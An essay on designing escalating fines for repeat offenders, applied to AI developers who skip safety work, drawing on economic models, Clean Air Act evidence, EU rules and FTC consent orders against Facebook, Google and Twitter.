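Suppose a developer could save $46 million by skipping safety work on this year's model and $80 million on next year's. If the fine is $450 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is $45 million, so the developer skips the work both times. Now suppose the fine doubles to $900 million for a company with a record. If the developer is caught this year, its expected penalty next year would be $90 million, so it would comply and forgo the $35 million it could otherwise have gained. A one-in-ten chance of losing $35 million is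 an expected loss of $3.5 million, which outweighs the $1 million the developer would gain by skipping the work this year, so it complies this year.

The uplift prevents only this year's violation. The developer still skips the work next year, when it has no record and the saving is larger. If it could save the same $50 million every year, the uplift would not prevent the first violation either. The developer would gain $5 million by skipping the work this year, and its record would create at most a one-in-ten chance of losing the same gain next year. A record therefore deters a company only when it expects to gain more from a later violation.

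A flat fine of $900 million would have stopped both violations, so the example does not explain why first-time offenders should pay less. Polinsky and Shavell's own best policy, as Emons describes it, charges the maximum to both young first-time offenders and older repeat offenders, and only older first-time offenders may pay less. That is more complicated than simply raising fines for repeat offenses. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a full penalty for a new company and a discount for one with years of good conduct. New York instead applies its lower maximum to any company's first violation, however new the company is.

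A record may also reveal how much an offender gains from the offence. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, consider offenders with different gains that the government cannot see. Someone who offends again after paying a fine probably gains a lot from the offence, so a higher fine may be necessary to stop them. But a higher fine for repeat offenders may be best in only one of the model's four cases, which depend on what people gain. A lower fine may be best in another, and the fine should stay the same in the other two.

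### Allowing for mistakes

A more convincing reason to be lenient about a first offence is that it may be an accident. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, gives the example of a taxpayer who leaves income off a tax return. The authorities can see the omission but cannot tell whether the taxpayer forgot or cheated. If they punish every omission, they will punish some honest people, but if they accept every excuse, people will cheat.

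If the situation arises only once, the government has to choose between these evils. If it arises repeatedly, the government can look at the record. In Rubinstein's solution, it punishes an offence only if the person's past rate of offences is higher than accidents could explain. Write α for the rate of accidents among careful people and *t* for the number of past occasions. The government punishes a new offence when the past rate exceeds

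α + √(2*k*α(1 − α) × ln ln *t* / *t*),

where *k* is any number above 1. The square root is an allowance for bad luck, and it shrinks as the record grows.

Suppose careful developers accidentally break a rule in 10 percent of their releases, and *k* is 1.1. After 20 releases, the threshold is about 20.4 percent, so the regulator would fine a developer for a new breach only if at least five of the 20 had also involved a breach. After 100 releases, the threshold falls to about 15.5 percent. Rubinstein proves that a careful person will almost certainly be punished only a finite number of times over an endless series of occasions, and that nobody can do better in the long run by cheating. A fixed allowance would not work, because if the government always tolerated 5 percentage points more than the accident rate, people would cheat just often enough to stay within it.

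The policy requires a long record. A developer that releases five models a year would take 20 years to reach 100 releases, and its offences during that time could do great damage. Rubinstein also takes the accident rate as given, whereas a developer chooses how much to spend on preventing accidents. A regulator that accepted a 10 percent rate as normal would remove much of the developer's reason to reduce it.

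The argument for higher repeat penalties is stronger for minor and ambiguous rules. A careful company can file late or misread a vague framework, and a low first penalty limits the harm if the regulator makes a wrong decision. According to Emons, a model by Chu, Hu and Huang shows that a government can lower the fine for first offences and raise it slightly for later ones without weakening deterrence. Innocent people then lose less, because a court is unlikely to convict the same innocent person twice. Miceli develops another explanation, that a first penalty can teach companies what a rule requires.

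### Watching past offenders more closely

Regulators can also inspect companies with a record of violations more often. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why companies often obey environmental rules even when enforcement seems weak. *Regulatory dealing* describes this paradox in the US, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying, yet companies comply much of the time.

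*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes Harrington's model, in which companies move between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on what inspectors find. A simplified version uses the same fine for both groups. Suppose the law caps fines at $80 million and a developer saves $50 million each time it skips safety work. Regulators inspect one in ten releases by ordinary companies and half the releases by companies on a watch list. A company goes on the list when an inspection finds a violation and comes off when an inspection finds it complying.

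A developer that is off the list skips the work, because doing so saves $50 million per release and the expected penalty is only $8 million. Regulators catch it after ten releases on average and put it on the list, where the expected penalty is $40 million. That is still less than the saving, but the developer complies in order to get off the list, which takes two releases on average. Over these twelve releases, it saves $500 million and pays one $80 million fine, an average gain of $35 million per release. If it skipped the work on every release, it would stay on the list and gain only $10 million per release.

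The watch list requires about two inspections for every twelve releases. If regulators spread those inspections evenly, each release would have a one-in-six chance of inspection and an expected penalty of about $13 million, and the developer would never comply. With the list, the developer complies on two releases out of twelve, which is still a poor result for a safety rule.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all companies are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a laboratory, compliance changed less sharply between the groups than the model predicts. A watch list is most useful to a regulator with thousands of companies to inspect and few inspectors. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator with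 a modest staff could inspect all of them closely.

Closer inspection also reduces the need for a higher fine, because a smaller fine can deter a company that is more likely to be caught. Emons reports that the legal scholar David Dana argued on these grounds for lower penalties for repeat offenders. Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, considers the opposite case, in which offenders learn from experience how to avoid detection. If a developer's second violation were half as likely to be detected, the fine would have to double. It is hard to say which case applies to AI developers, because regulators learn from an investigation where to look, but the developer also learns how it was caught.

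### When the first offence should cost most

Emons concluded that if offenders have limited wealth, the first fine should take all of it and the second should be zero. In his model, a person can offend in each of two periods, gains *b* each time and has total wealth *W* to pay fines. The government wants to deter both offences while spending as little as possible on detection. Any money it reserves for the second fine is unavailable for the first.

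Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion in assets and would save $50 million each time it skipped safety work. The table shows the lowest probability of detection that would deter the laboratory from every pattern of offending, including plans that depend on whether the regulator catches the first violation.

| First fine | Second fine | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $750 million | 20% |
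| $500 million | $500 million | 10% |
| $750 million | $250 million | About 7% |
| $1 billion | Nothing | About 5.3% |

Raising the first fine works better than raising the second because the laboratory is much more likely to pay it. If each violation has a one-in-ten chance of detection, a laboratory that offends in both periods has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying the second fine. If the regulator misses the first violation and catches the second, the laboratory has no record and pays the first-offence amount.

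In the last row, the second violation carries no fine, so the most tempting plan is to skip the work once and skip it again only if caught. The laboratory would save $50 million, with a 5.3 percent chance of paying $1 billion and then saving another $50 million. The expected gains and losses are equal, and Emons derives the lowest workable probability of being caught, *b* / (*W* − *b*), from that equality.

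The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI developers. A company can raise money between violations, so it may still be able to pay a second fine after paying the first. The model also assumes that the fines deter everyone. If some companies offend anyway, they will keep offending, because the second violation carries no fine. In *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons (2004) found that a government that wants revenue would stick to this schedule after a first offence if the gain and harm from the offence were not too large. Otherwise, equal fines are best.

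The result can reverse if people sometimes break the law by accident. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) assumes that even honest people do, and finds that fines should fall with each offence if the gain from offending is small and rise if it is large. Rising fines "make being honest more attractive", since an honest person who has an accident pays only the low first fine, but they do not make a life of crime less attractive. *Sanctions for repeat offenders* (2017) also allows for accidents and finds that constant, rising or falling fines can each be best, depending on offenders' wealth.

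Fines for the largest developers are usually limited by the statutory cap, not by wealth. Emons notes that when the law limits each fine separately, the best policy is typically to charge the maximum every time. New York could collect $3 million from any company large enough to fall under its Act, so limited wealth gives it no reason to charge less for a first violation. The argument about limited wealth is more relevant to a laboratory with little money that could cause a disaster, because a regulator that left part of the laboratory's assets for a second fine would waste them.

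### Evidence from air pollution

The best evidence that escalation works comes from the US Clean Air Act. The EPA classifies plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) studied 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013.

For example, someone at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve in 2011 that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak put the refinery on the high-priority list. A small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, then brought twice the usual fine. The refinery made two investments in pollution controls and monitoring, and came off the list in 2013.

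Plants on the list invested in pollution controls in 17.5 percent of quarters, compared with 4.9 percent for other violators. Listed plants may have had bigger problems to fix, so the researchers did not rely on this comparison. They used plants' investment decisions to estimate how much fines, inspections, listing and repairs cost them, then simulated how plants would respond to different fines.

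| Simulated policy | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Current escalating fines | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fines for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fines for all violators, damage unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Fines for listed plants doubled | $360 | $1.48 million |
| Fines equal to the extra damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

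Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total in fines, or the EPA would have to collect 519 percent more in fines to keep damage the same. These estimates are uncertain, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the average fine in the third row runs from $1,465 to $6,750, though even the low end is more than four times the current fine.

Steeper escalation achieves much less. Doubling the fines for listed plants raises total fines by 13 percent but cuts damage by only 3.3 percent. Current fines are already about 13 times higher for listed plants than for other violators. Modestly higher fines for repeat offenders may capture most of the benefit, although the researchers did not test where it starts to run out.

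The last row shows fines set by the formula at the start of this section, which bases them on harm. These fines reduce pollution the most, but they are 173 times higher than current fines. Escalation is worthwhile only if large fines cause problems for the regulator, such as political opposition or lawsuits. Blundell and colleagues believe that the EPA faces such problems. AI regulators probably do too, since the companies they would fine are among the richest in the world.

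A more basic problem with applying the result to AI is that, in the study's model, violations occur by chance and the plant decides only whether to pay for repairs afterwards. This favours escalation, because fining a plant before it has had time to make repairs achieves nothing. In a simple two-period case, Blundell and colleagues show that a regulator can prompt repairs without collecting any fines, by penalising only plants that were caught and then did not invest. But the model cannot show whether a low first fine makes companies less careful before their first violation, which is the more important question for an AI developer about to release a dangerous AI system.

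In a laboratory experiment, by contrast, falling fines deterred people more than rising ones, as Emons, one of the experimenters, had predicted. Volunteers in the experiment, reported in *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, 2017), decided twice in a row whether to risk a fine. They took fewer risks after a conviction, even though their chance of getting caught had not changed, so a first penalty may make people more cautious even if the next one is no higher. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor model of a company with lawyers and a release schedule, but the experiment did test the decision to commit a first offence, which the Clean Air Act study did not.

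Studies disagree about how often price-fixing companies offend again. The economist John Connor's *Recidivism Revealed* (2010) describes repeat offending as common among members of international cartels. Three US Justice Department officials, Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, replied in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that they had found none in the United States since 1999. Much of the disagreement is over definitions. A company that joined five cartels before it was first caught is a repeat offender if researchers count every cartel, but not if they count only those it joined after a conviction. Neither study isolates the effect of higher fines for repeat offenders, and in the United States the risk of prison for executives may also discourage repeat offending.

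### What counts as a repeat

Legislators face the same problem of definition when they write higher penalties for repeat offenders into law. EU competition law, the EU's Digital Markets Act and the GDPR each treat a company's past violations differently.

| Rule | Increase for a repeat | How far back | Which earlier violations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cartel fining guidelines (2006) | Up to 100% of the basic amount for each earlier infringement | No limit | The same or similar, found by the Commission or a national authority |
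| Digital Markets Act, Article 30 | Cap rises from 10% to 20% of worldwide turnover | Eight years | The same or similar, in the same service, found in a Commission decision |
| GDPR, Article 83(2)(e) | No figure | No limit | Any "relevant" earlier infringement |
| New York, RAISE Act | Cap rises from $1 million to $3 million | Not stated | Not stated |

Repeat offending raises the fine itself under the cartel guidelines, but only the cap under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. If the basic amount of a cartel fine is €200 million and the company has two earlier infringements, the Commission can add up to €200 million for each, for a total of up to €600 million. But EU law caps cartel fines at 10 percent of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €5 billion would pay at most €500 million.

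The Digital Markets Act avoids this problem, but a higher cap makes no difference if fines stay far below it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Act, less than 0.2 percent of Apple's annual sales. It could triple that fine for a repeat violation and still be far below the ordinary 10 percent cap, let alone the 20 percent cap for repeat offenders. A law that raises only the cap also leaves the regulator free to ignore the company's record when setting a fine.

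Old violations are weaker evidence about a company's present managers. But in 2007 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a fine on the food group Danone that had been increased partly because of infringements the Commission found in 1974 and 1984. The fine was for a beer cartel in the 1990s. The EDPB tells authorities to give less weight to older infringements. It also says that a clean record does not justify a lower fine, because everyone is expected to obey the law. This rules out the good-conduct discount that Polinsky and Shavell's model can support.

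For AI developers, a short look-back period would be a mistake because investigations take so long. Ireland took almost seven years to decide its case against Tinder. If the law ignored violations more than three years old, a company's record could expire before the regulator finished its next case. Eight years, as in the Digital Markets Act, seems more workable. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so eight years would cover all of the history of today's chatbot business.

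Slow decisions can also delay the higher penalty. Under the cartel guidelines, an infringement is a repeat only if it continues or begins after an authority has found the earlier one. If a developer released four models a year, each in breach of the same rule, and the regulator took three years to decide the first case, the developer could release twelve models at the first-offence rate. A law could instead treat violations after the regulator's formal notice as repeats, and cancel the increase if a court later found that the first violation had not happened.

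A law that raises penalties for repeat offenders has to define which earlier violations count. If only the same violation counts, a developer already fined for skipping a required test can still get the first-offence rate for hiding an incident. If any violation counts, a late ownership filing could triple the penalty for a dangerous release years later. "The same or similar" is a reasonable compromise, though its meaning is open to dispute. The Digital Markets Act's requirement that the repeat concern the same service would suit AI badly, because developers replace their models so often that a rule tied to the same model would almost never apply.

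A regulator that wants a company's record to follow its whole corporate group has to name the parent company in the first case, even if the fine is small. In 2007 the European Commission raised ThyssenKrupp's fine for a lift cartel by half, to about €480 million, because companies in the group had taken part in an earlier stainless steel cartel. The General Court removed the increase in 2011, cutting the fine to about €320 million, because the Commission's decision on the earlier cartel had held subsidiaries responsible, not the parent.

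Legislators would also have to decide whether a laboratory's record of offenses applies to a new company started by its former researchers, or to a large company that buys the laboratory. If a sale erased the record, an owner could easily escape it by selling the laboratory. But if the record applied to every part of the buyer's business, careful companies might refuse to buy badly run laboratories and improve them.

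A company that settles usually admits nothing. Under the Digital Markets Act, only a formal decision that a company broke the rules starts the eight-year period in which a repeat violation can bring a higher fine. Suppose an uplift would add $500 million to a developer's next fine, and the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a fine. The developer would then pay up to $50 million extra to settle and avoid a record. The regulator would get more money and a quicker result, but the developer's next violation would still count as a first offence. If settlements did count, more companies would fight in court.

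A settlement can also include an order that carries its own penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid such a penalty when it settled with the US Federal Trade Commission a second time.

### The same fault in two models

Frontier developers release several models a year, often using the same tests, safeguards and staff, so one mistake can affect every release. The safeguards in dispute for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, came into question again five months later. If a court decided that two models should have had the safeguards, it would have to decide whether this was one violation or two.

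The New York State Senate's text penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and does not mention models, so a court could treat the same fault in several models as one continuing failure or as a separate failure with each release. For three models with the same fault, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if the court found one failure. If it found three, the maximum would be $3 million or $7 million, depending on how it interpreted the undefined term "subsequent violation".

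How the developer saved money is a useful guide to the number of violations. Suppose it should have tested three models separately, at $50 million each, but tested none of them, saving $150 million. If regulators catch one such developer in ten and would discover all three failures together, the total fine has to exceed $1.5 billion to deter this. With a single $500 million fine, the second and third violations would add nothing to the penalty. Counting each release as a separate violation gives the right total without a higher penalty for repeat offending.

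Now suppose the developer skipped one $50 million test of a component that all three models share. It saved that money only once, so one $500 million fine is enough to remove the gain. Three fines would be excessive if the aim were only to make the test worth doing. But each release may expose different people to the fault, so a regulator that bases fines on harm would have a reason to fine each one.

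An uplift makes more sense for releases that follow a warning, because a developer that repeats a fault the regulator has already described can no longer call it an accident. But the regulator also knows what to look for, so it is much more likely to detect the fault. If the chance of detection rises from one in ten to one in two, an ordinary $500 million fine has an expected cost of $250 million, five times the $50 million saved by skipping a test. A large enough ordinary fine would therefore make the uplift unnecessary. At New York's rates, even a developer certain to be caught and fined the $3 million maximum would be $47 million better off by skipping the test.

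The law would also have to define a new release, because developers sell the same model in several sizes and update models after launch. If every version counted, a developer that fixed a small bug each week could commit 52 violations a year from a single fault, which would give it a reason to delay repairs. Counting only models with a new name would miss large changes made under an existing name. A better test is whether the developer's framework, or a minimum standard in the law, required a new safety assessment before the change. A bug fix would then add no violation, while an update that gave a model dangerous new abilities would count as a new release even if the model kept its name.

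## Consent orders at the US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives its customers. It can obtain an order telling the company to stop, and a company that later breaks the order can owe up to $53,088 per violation. Penalties therefore start close to zero and rise with repeat offenses.

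### From an order to a penalty

The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company that the FTC accuses can contest the charges or settle. If it settles, it accepts a binding order without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review (FTC, 2025). Privacy orders usually last 20 years. They forbid further false claims of the same kind, and many require an outside assessor to check the company's practices every two years.

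If the company breaks the order, the FTC can ask the Justice Department to sue for penalties, and a federal judge decides the amount. The $53,088 maximum (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025) normally rises with inflation every year. The White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts for 2026 (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026) because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data.

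Suppose the developer in the earlier examples saves $50 million by skipping safety work and tells its customers that it did the work. In a first case, it owes no penalty. If it is already under an order and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it, so a court would have to find at least 9,419 violations. The court could easily reach that number by counting each customer who read the false claim as a violation. If it counts each day instead, the developer would have to keep making the claim for almost 26 years, which is longer than the order lasts.

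The FTC can penalise a first offence in two situations. The first is when a company breaks one of the FTC's formal rules, which cover practices such as telemarketing and fake reviews. The second is when the FTC has already won an administrative ruling, in a contested case against another company, that a practice is unfair or deceptive. It can then send the ruling to other companies and seek penalties from any that knowingly do the same thing. Settlements do not count for this purpose, and the FTC settles nearly all its first cases, so it can rarely use this power.

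For decades the FTC also used section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions only injunctions, to ask courts to make first offenders hand back their gains. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not let courts award money, and it threw out a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender. The FTC can still seek refunds when a company breaks a rule, or after winning an administrative order if it proves that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It probably could not prove this about a developer that sincerely misread its own safety framework.

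A consent order resembles Harrington's watch list because an assessor and the FTC watch the company more closely. But an order normally runs its full term, even if the company behaves well.

### Facebook's first order

In 2011 the FTC filed an eight-count complaint against Facebook. It alleged that Facebook had made public some information that users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends. It also alleged that outside apps could see nearly all of a user's data, although Facebook had promised they would see only what they needed. Facebook settled without paying a penalty. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy protections and required a privacy programme with regular outside assessments.

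By the government's account, Facebook began to break the order four months later. According to *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High*, an analysis by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Facebook in December 2012 removed a warning that apps used by a person's friends could see that person's data. Most apps kept this access until April 2015, and a few favoured ones kept it until June 2018. One app with about 250,000 users gathered data on at least 50 million of their friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the data to profile American voters.

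Chopra (2019), one of the FTC's Democratic commissioners, pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy practices during this period. The FTC announced its investigation only after newspapers broke the story in March 2018. Even with a binding order and a paid assessor in place, the chance of detection depended on a whistleblower and the press.

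### The $5 billion settlement

Facebook set aside $3 billion for the FTC case in April 2019 and warned investors that the loss could reach $5 billion, according to Willkie's *Facebook settlement with FTC confirmed* (2019). On 12 July newspapers reported that the FTC had voted three to two, along party lines, to accept $5 billion. Facebook's shares closed up 1.8 percent that day, according to Reuters' *U.S. regulators approve $5 billion Facebook settlement over privacy issues* (2019). MIT Technology Review put the gain in market value at about $10 billion and attributed it to the settlement leaving Facebook's business model alone. However, investors had known for three months that Facebook would probably lose billions, so one day's rise does not show that the penalty cost shareholders nothing.

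The three Republican commissioners defended the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook. In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) put the penalty at about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23 percent of its profit. The GDPR's cap of 4 percent of revenue would have allowed less than half as much.

The three commissioners said they judged the amount by asking whether the settlement was at least as good as what they could reasonably win in court. Their main comparison was a 2017 case against the satellite television company Dish Network over illegal telemarketing. The theoretical maximum penalty was more than $727 billion, and the judge imposed $168 million. That was the largest civil penalty a court had imposed in a contested FTC consumer case, and it equaled 12 percent of Dish's profits. Facebook was paying almost twice that share of its profits.

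This reasoning does not use the number of people whose data Facebook exposed, or an estimate of what Facebook gained. The maximum penalty in 2019 was $42,530 per violation, so $5 billion equals about 118,000 violations, far fewer than the tens of millions of Americans affected. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that a court would have counted each day as a violation, rather than each person affected. About 2,000 days passed between December 2012 and June 2018, so the maximum would have been roughly $85 million. If the institute was right, the FTC got almost 60 times as much by settling as it could have won at trial on that charge.

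### Whether $5 billion removed the gain

Chopra argued that a penalty should exceed what a company gains by breaking an order, and objected that his colleagues had not estimated Facebook's gain. He thought a careful estimate would come to well over $5 billion, because Facebook had attracted app developers with users' data while it was trying to build a mobile business.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute estimated Facebook's gain at $462.5 million at most. It started with the $7.4 billion that Facebook earned from apps in the United States during the period. It assumed that a quarter of users would have opted out if Facebook had been honest with them, and that access to their data accounted for a quarter of the revenue. Both assumptions are guesses, and the calculation leaves out revenue from ads that Facebook showed on its own pages to people who kept coming back because of the apps.

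Even on the institute's figure, the penalty does not look excessive once the chance of escaping detection is included. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a penalty of more than $4.6 billion is needed to offset a gain of $462.5 million. If the chance is one in two, about $925 million is enough. If Chopra is right about the gain, $5 billion would be too little even if detection were certain.

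### The executives and the new order

Chopra and the other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, also criticized the terms. The settlement released Facebook and its officers and directors from all claims that they had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including claims about violations the FTC had not yet found. Chopra noted that the majority cited no sworn testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, or any other officer. He contrasted this with the FTC's treatment of small companies, whose executives it regularly questions and charges. According to Law & Crime, Slaughter called the release "unjustified" by the investigation. She wanted to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

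The majority replied that a judge would have been unlikely to remove Zuckerberg or reorganise the board, and that the settlement limited his power in other ways. He has to certify to the FTC every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies with the order, and a false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties. Facebook also has to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified product, and report within 30 days any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

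Chopra thought these duties consisted mostly of paperwork. The order requires Facebook to document risks and describe how it will reduce them, but sets no limit on acceptable risk. He compared this to letting carmakers write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. The safety frameworks that California and New York require of AI developers are open to the same objection, since the developer chooses the tests.

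The majority answered that the FTC can obtain only what it wins in court or by negotiation, and that setting limits on data collection is up to Congress. *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* (Polonetsky, 2019) instead called for stronger penalty powers for the FTC.

Judge Timothy Kelly approved Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in April 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning" but deferred to the agency, and warned that he might not accept a similar deal if new allegations arose, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook's Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020).

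### The attempt to tighten the order

In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had again failed to put in place the effective privacy programme that the 2012 and 2020 orders required. The majority of commissioners had written in 2019 that a new violation could justify a penalty above $5 billion, but the FTC did not ask for one. Instead, it proposed to rewrite the order through an internal procedure, adding restrictions such as a ban on selling minors' data for targeted advertising.

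Meta argued that only Kelly's court could change the terms. Kelly ruled that he had no jurisdiction, but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking Kelly to let the FTC proceed. In November Meta's lawyer repeated that only his court had jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Three and a half years after the FTC's third set of accusations, Meta has paid no further penalty under the order and the restrictions have not taken effect.

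A state has obtained a far larger penalty for a first offence. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects including data privacy and its response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The jury counted about 43 million violations of state law (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the total came to $219.5 billion, which Judge Francis Mathew cut to $25 billion.

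The count is about 1.7 million violations per lie in a state of about 2.1 million people, so it seems to follow the size of the audience. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Mathew also listed "the size of New Mexico audiences reached" among his reasons for applying the $5,000 rate, so reach seems to have affected both the number of violations and the penalty for each. The judge set interest at 15 percent, or $3.75 billion, a year until Meta pays, so Meta does not gain from delay as companies do with Irish fines. Meta says it will win on appeal.

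### Google and Twitter

Google and Twitter have also paid penalties for breaking FTC privacy orders. The table shows each penalty as a share of the company's revenue in the previous year.

| Company | Year of order | Penalty | Share of revenue | Alleged violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2011 | $22.5 million in 2012 | 0.06% | Misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking |
| Facebook | 2012 | $5 billion in 2019 | 9% | Misled users about who could see their data |
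| Twitter | 2011 | $150 million in 2022 | 3% | Used contact details given for security to target advertisements |

Google's penalty equaled about five hours of its revenue. It was more than five times the FTC's upper estimate of Google's gain, $4 million, so it would deter a company that saw at least an 18 percent chance of being caught. Of the three penalties, this is the only one that the FTC publicly compared with the company's gain.

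Twitter paid $150 million for a violation that involved more than 140 million users, or about $1 for each. That equals the maximum penalty for about 3,200 violations at the 2022 rate. When courts set these penalties, they consider harm to the public, which a wide reach can increase, along with the company's good or bad faith, its ability to pay, its gain from the violation and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. But all three companies settled, and the amounts were not proportional to their users or revenue.

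The government's complaints suggest that the first orders did little to change the companies' conduct. Google and Facebook allegedly broke theirs within months, and Twitter within little more than two years. Other companies, however, may have obeyed their orders without attracting attention. The effect of the larger penalties is harder to judge, since Meta disputes the 2023 allegations and no court has ruled on them. None of the three settlements required an executive to pay anything.

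### AI companies and the FTC since 2025

Some of the largest AI developers are bound by FTC privacy orders. Meta's lasts until 2040 and Google's until at least 2031. Twitter's 2022 order lasts 20 years and covers the company's successors. Twitter, now X, merged with the AI developer xAI in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to be under an FTC order. The privacy orders apply if a developer misuses personal data to train a chatbot, but a model that helps someone build a weapon would not normally violate them.

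Several smaller companies have accepted orders about their AI products. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Workado claimed that its tool detected AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy, but the FTC alleged that it was 53 percent accurate on general text. The FTC finalized both orders in 2025. Both companies had made specific claims about their products that a test could disprove.

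The FTC also finalized an order in December 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive shoppers. The two Republican commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, finding that the complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened innovation.

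That decision weakens the system for AI developers in particular. A company faces the penalty for a second offence only while its order is in force, so it will discount the penalty if it expects a future administration to cancel the order. If a developer believes there is an even chance that its order will be cancelled before a violation comes to court, the expected penalty falls by half.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The penalty for ignoring such an order is $698 a day, or about $255,000 a year, and the FTC can also ask a court to compel an answer.

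### A first case over a safety promise

A developer's published safety framework could support an FTC case against it, as Facebook's voluntary promises did in 2011. The FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A developer that promised to test every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests would have made a false claim.

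The FTC would find it harder to prove that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices, because few people read a safety framework before they subscribe to a chatbot. The agency would have a better case against a statement in an advertisement or sales document, or against a promise to business customers, who may ask about safeguards before they buy.

Ambiguous wording in a developer's framework, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, might help the FTC more than it would help a prosecutor under California's SB 53. Under long-standing FTC policy, if reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways, the company is responsible for the misleading one. A developer could therefore follow its framework as its own lawyers understand it and still deceive its customers.

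The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. This could cover a dangerous release even if the developer made no false promise. But the FTC would have to show that injury was likely, and experts disagree about how likely rare catastrophes are.

A successful first case would produce an order and probably no penalty. The order could require outside assessments of the developer's safety tests and a quarterly certificate from its chief executive, as Facebook's does for privacy. It would also make the developer liable to penalties for later false statements, though these might be small. For example, the developer might then falsely claim for 180 days that it had safeguards on a model it used only internally. If a court counted each day as a separate violation,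 the maximum penalty would be about $9.6 million, less than a fifth of the $50 million it had saved.

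## Fines on online platforms for content moderation failures

Social networks and online marketplaces handle far more posts and listings than their staff can check, so some illegal ones always get through. Germany, the UK and the EU have all passed laws that fine a platform for having an inadequate system for dealing with illegal material, rather than for each illegal post it misses. Regulators still have to decide how bad a system is and how large the fine should be, but they don't have to count violations, which caused so much trouble in the White Castle case.

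### Why these laws fine the system

Suppose a post earns a platform one cent in advertising, and the law sets a fine of €1,000 for each illegal post the platform leaves up. If regulators catch one in ten, each illegal post left up costs the platform €100 on average. The platform is then better off deleting any post with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being illegal. It might delete thousands of lawful posts for each illegal one, because deleting a lawful post costs it only a cent.

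If the fine depends on a platform's whole moderation system, deleting one more doubtful post barely reduces it. But if the regulator judges that system mainly by how much illegal material remains online, the platform again has an incentive to delete doubtful posts.

| Law | Highest fine | Role of user numbers | Role of earlier violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), 2017 to 2024 | €50 million | Covered networks with more than 2 million registered users in Germany, and larger networks had higher starting amounts | Officials could raise the fine |
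| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover for each infringement | The largest platforms have extra duties, and wide reach makes an infringement graver | Regulators must consider recurrence, but the Act gives no figure |
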